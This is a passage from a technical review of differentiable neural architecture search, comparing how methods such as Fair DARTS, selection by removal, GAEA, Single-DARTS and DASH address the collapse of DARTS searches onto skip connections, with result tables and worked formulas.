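| Softmax, fading random noise on the skip connections' α | 4 | 2.88 ± 0.23% |
| Separate sigmoids | 7 | 2.67 ± 0.15% |
| Separate sigmoids with the additional loss term | 7 | About 2.6% |
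| Random choice with two skip connections | 7 | 2.99 ± 0.24% |
| The same, but only larger networks | 7 | 2.86 ± 0.28% |

Plain DARTS averaged 3.24% error. Most of the improvement comes from the sigmoids, which lower the error to 2.67% without the additional loss term. When Chu and colleagues added that term to plain DARTS, which uses a softmax, even more skip connections accumulated and the error stayed at 3.23%.

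Randomly chosen networks with exactly two skip connections had a lower average error than the networks DARTS found. An error just below 3% therefore shows that a method avoided too many skip connections, but not that its gradient pointed towards good architectures. Fair DARTS does somewhat better than these random networks, so its search probably contributes something.

Removing skip connections from the search space barely improved on plain DARTS. No other operation came to dominate within the standard search length, not even pooling, which also has no weights. This suggests that skip connections have a special advantage early in the search, beyond having no weights.

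Fair DARTS uses sigmoids, which allow a convolution to keep a high weight when the skip connection's weight is also high. An excess of skip connections therefore does less damage, but this doesn't show that the first-order gradient is accurate. Convolutions might still lose weight in a longer Fair DARTS search, as they did in the single-edge test by Jiang and colleagues.

### Choosing operations by the accuracy lost without them

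The methods above change how the search trains the supernet. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS*, kept the DARTS supernet and changed only how they extracted an architecture from it. Their baseline in the original space is first-order DARTS, with its published error of 3.00%. The new selection works as follows:

1. Pick an edge at random.
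2. Remove each of its operations in turn, and measure the supernet's validation accuracy without it.
3. Keep the operation whose removal lowers the accuracy most, and delete the others on that edge.
4. Train the remaining supernet for five epochs, then go to the next edge.

The same test then decides which two incoming edges each node keeps.

In S2, the operation with the larger α was often not the better one. The skip connection had a larger α than the convolution on 12 of the 14 edges. Wang, Cheng and colleagues then reduced each edge to one of the two operations and trained the rest of the supernet until it converged again. The supernet did better with the convolution on half of the edges.

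The next table compares test errors on CIFAR-10. The last column shows the errors when every α was held at zero during the search, so that each operation had equal weight.

| Search space | Largest α | Selection by removal | Selection by removal, α fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.00% | 2.61% | 2.87% |
| S1 | 3.84% | 3.50% | 2.86% |
| S2 | 4.85% | 2.79% | 2.59% |
| S3 | 3.34% | 2.49% | 2.52% |
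| S4 | 7.20% | 2.64% | 2.58% |
| NAS-Bench-201 | 45.7% | 11.89% | 6.20% |

The 2.61% in the original space is an average over four searches. Picking the largest α with the same extra training between choices gave 2.85%, so some of the gain comes from that training. On NAS-Bench-201, the architectures chosen by α got worse as the search went on, while selection by removal kept finding better ones in the same supernets.

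A supernet trained with the first-order gradient can therefore contain a good architecture even when selecting by α gives a bad one. Wang, Cheng and colleagues conclude that much of the poor performance comes from how the architecture is selected.

The results with fixed α complicate this conclusion. On NAS-Bench-201, training α nearly doubled the error, from 6.20% to 11.89%, even though the selection no longer used α to rank the operations. The updates to α must therefore have made the supernet less useful. An inaccurate gradient or overfitting could cause this damage, which is also consistent with the test in which Bi and colleagues retrained the supernet without discretising it and found a worse mixture when g2 was missing. Even the 6.20% error is only about as good as random search, which averages 6.30% on this benchmark.

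Wang, Cheng and colleagues also argue that a large α for the skip connection is a natural result of good training. In their view, every edge in a cell estimates the same ideal feature map, as successive layers in a residual network do. Swapping two edges in every cell lowered the supernet's accuracy only from 88.44% to 81.09%, while swapping layers in VGG, which has no skip connections, lowered its accuracy from 92.69% to 9.83%.

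For an edge with one convolution and one skip connection, let V_conv and V_skip be the variances of their errors as estimates of the ideal map, and C the covariance of those errors. The share that minimises the variance of the edge's error is

$$p_{skip}=\frac{V_{conv}-C}{V_{conv}+V_{skip}-2C}$$

With V_conv = 2, V_skip = 1 and C = 0.5, the best share for the skip connection is 0.75. As the supernet improves, the input to the edge gets closer to the ideal map. If this lowers V_skip to 0.6, the skip connection's best share rises to 0.94. The convolution may still be essential, though, because it supplies the correction that the next edge builds on.

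The formula holds the convolution's output fixed while its share changes, which is the same simplification that first-order DARTS makes, so this argument doesn't show that a more accurate gradient would also favour skip connections. If m is the ideal map and p the convolution's share, a convolution that could adapt freely would learn to output (m − (1 − p)x)/p. The edge would then produce m exactly for any p above zero, so the share wouldn't matter. Real convolutions can't adapt this freely, especially with batch normalisation, so the skip connection may keep some advantage, but we can't estimate its size from the formula.

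### A different step along the same gradient

Li, Khodak and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry-Aware Gradient Algorithms for Neural Architecture Search*, changed only the rule that turns the gradient into an update. They state that their variant of DARTS modifies the first-order version. Their method, GAEA, adjusts the operations' shares directly by multiplication. If g_o is the derivative of the validation loss with respect to the share p_o, and η is the step size, the update is

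$$p_o\;\leftarrow\;\frac{p_o\,e^{-\eta g_o}}{\sum_{o'}p_{o'}\,e^{-\eta g_{o'}}}$$

Suppose three operations each have a one-third share of an edge, their derivatives are −1, 0 and 1, and η is 0.1. The multipliers are then 1.105, 1 and 0.905, and the new shares are 0.367, 0.332 and 0.301.

In terms of α, this rule subtracts ηg_o from each parameter. Ordinary gradient descent through the softmax subtracts ηp_o(g_o − ḡ), where ḡ is the average derivative weighted by the shares. The parameter of an operation with a share of 0.01 therefore moves a hundred times more slowly under ordinary gradient descent, which makes it hard for a convolution to recover once its share has fallen. DARTS uses the Adam optimiser, which rescales the steps, so the difference is probably smaller in practice.

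Li and colleagues tried both rules on NAS-Bench-201 with separate data for α and w, as in DARTS, and with shared data. The table gives the test accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Update rule | Separate data | Same data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DARTS | 54.30 ± 0.00% | 84.39 ± 3.82% |
| Exponentiated (GAEA) | 91.63 ± 2.57% | 94.10 ± 0.29% |

With separate data, changing the update rule raised accuracy by 37 points and avoided the all-skip cell. In direct searches on ImageNet-16-120, the same change raised accuracy from 28.96% to 45.69%. The objective and the gradient formula stayed the same, so these results are among the clearest evidence that dropping the second-order term isn't sufficient to cause collapse.

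However, GAEA settles on a few operations much sooner than standard DARTS. It may avoid the collapse by settling on an architecture before errors in the gradient have pushed α very far, which would resemble early stopping. In the table, its accuracy is about two points below random search with separate data and slightly above it with the same data.

In the original space, Li and colleagues applied their rule to PC-DARTS and lowered the average error from 2.57% to 2.50%. Discretisation still sharply reduced the supernet's accuracy, from 75.07% to 33.23% with the new rule and from 72.17% to 15.27% without it. A method can therefore find good architectures even when its mixture of operations is far from a single choice on each edge.

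### Problems in which the missing term is zero

The right-hand column of the GAEA table is weaker evidence against the idea that the missing term causes the collapse. When α and w use the same images, g2 is zero at trained weights, so using the same images for both should help if the missing term is the cause.

*Single-DARTS* (Hou, Jin and Chen, 2021) updated α and w together on the same batch, using the ordinary gradient for each. It compared three arrangements on NAS-Bench-201, running five searches for each with a learning rate of 0.005.

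| Images used for α and w | CIFAR-10 test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Separate sets | 61.88 ± 10.72% |
| Same set, different batches | 84.34 ± 0.02% |
| Same batch | 94.27 ± 0.13% |

With sigmoids in place of the softmax, all five Single-DARTS searches found an architecture with 94.36% accuracy, 0.01 points below the best in the benchmark.

Hou and colleagues attribute the collapse to bilevel optimisation itself. When the network weights and α are updated on separate data, a step that improves a convolution on the training batch does little for the validation batch, so the convolution gains weight more slowly than operations that need no training. When both updates use the same batch, the step directly lowers the loss that also updates α. But the derivation assumes that successive steps use the same images. An ordinary search draws a new batch each time, so the derivation doesn't fully explain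 the extra ten points from sharing a batch.

The success of Single-DARTS fits their explanation as well as the missing-term and overfitting explanations. It fits the overfitting one because, without separate validation images, convolutions no longer lose weight for overfitting the training images. But using the same data for the network weights and the architecture doesn't work everywhere. In the original search space, Liu and colleagues did worse than random search that way, and so did GOLD-NAS until it added data augmentation.

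A less noticeable result in *Single-DARTS* is more direct evidence that dropping the second-order term is not enough to cause collapse. With separate data and a learning rate of 0.001, plain DARTS reached 91.54 ± 1.26%. At 0.025, the published figures match those of the all-skip cell. But a lower rate may only delay the collapse. Hou and colleagues derive a limit, inversely proportional to the learning rate, on the number of steps before one operation takes nearly the whole edge. The limit can't be correct as stated, because it stays finite even for a share of exactly 1, which a softmax never reaches. Still, smaller steps should slow the drift, and 50 epochs at a fifth of the rate may correspond to only about ten epochs at the original rate.

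*DARTS without a Validation Set* replaces the validation loss with an estimate of training speed, the sum of the training losses over a stretch of training. It reports that this objective prevents the collapse onto skip connections on NAS-Bench-201 and in the original space. This result is hard to reconcile with the theory that DARTS favours skip connections because they train faster, since an objective that rewards fast training should make the collapse worse. It fits the missing-term explanation better, because dropping the validation images removes the mismatch between the two losses that makes g2 large. The fit isn't perfect, because the exact gradient of such a sum still depends on how α changes the weights during training.

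Freezing the weights also makes the second-order term zero, because frozen weights don't change with α. *DASH*, from May 2026, takes this approach with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with 36 layers. It first trains a linear-attention substitute for each layer to imitate the original. The search then uses a loss that penalises departures from the original model's output and the use of compute-heavy attention. Each search takes about 20 minutes on one processor.

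DASH compares its architectures with those of an earlier layer-selection method after giving both the same further training. With five full-attention layers, the DASH architecture scored 72.51 on a test of long-text retrieval, and the earlier method's scored 58.08. With nine or eighteen such layers, the gap was less than a point. First-order search can therefore work well when the candidates are already trained at the start.

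The DASH pilot runs that also trained the weights brought no consistent gain, but they don't show whether g2 would have helped, because the paper gives no figures for them and doesn't report that they included a second-order term. The setting is also a weak test of collapse. Every candidate has trained weights, and the cost penalty balances the pull towards full attention, so no candidate is favoured the way the skip connection is.

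### What happens after 200 epochs

Most of these results come from searches of standard length, and some fixes that work for 50 epochs fail later. P-DARTS and PC-DARTS both follow the first-order gradient. In their long search, Bi and colleagues ran P-DARTS without its limit on skip connections, and it collapsed. PC-DARTS still did slightly better than random search, but it kept only three trainable operations in its normal cell.

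Bi and colleagues argue that either variant can fail if the search runs long enough. PC-DARTS also declined in the 200-epoch test in *ZARTS*, which supports the view that some fixes only hide an error in the gradient until it accumulates.

DARTS− held up better. Its authors ran three searches for each length in each of three spaces.

| Search space | Trainable operations, 150 epochs | Trainable operations, 200 epochs | Test error, 200 epochs |
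|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.6 of 8 | 7.3 of 8 | 2.71 ± 0.11% |
| S2 | 6.0 of 8 | 8.0 of 8 | 2.65 ± 0.21% |
| S3 | 6.0 of 8 | 7.6 of 8 | 2.66 ± 0.09% |

These searches used the first-order gradient and separate validation data, and none collapsed. Λ-DARTS and the operation-level early stopping of Jiang and colleagues also ran for 200 epochs with the first-order gradient without collapsing. A long search without the second-order term therefore doesn't have to end in skip connections.

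The DARTS− test is limited because β stayed at 1 until the last 50 epochs, so the search never ran for long with a weak extra path. The search also doesn't seem to have settled, since the number of trainable operations kept rising, and in S2 all three of the longest searches chose a convolution for every position in the normal cell. The extra path may have turned the drift towards convolutions instead of stopping it. The test error would barely reveal such a drift, because too many convolutions do much less damage than too many skip connections.

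In tests on P-DARTS, the fading skip connection from DARTS−, which ignores g2, worked about as well as ZARTS updates, which capture much more of the weights' response. Without its restrictions on skip connections, P-DARTS had an average error of 3.52 ± 0.55% over three searches. Adding the DARTS− connection lowered this to 2.72 ± 0.04%, and using ZARTS updates lowered it to 2.80%.
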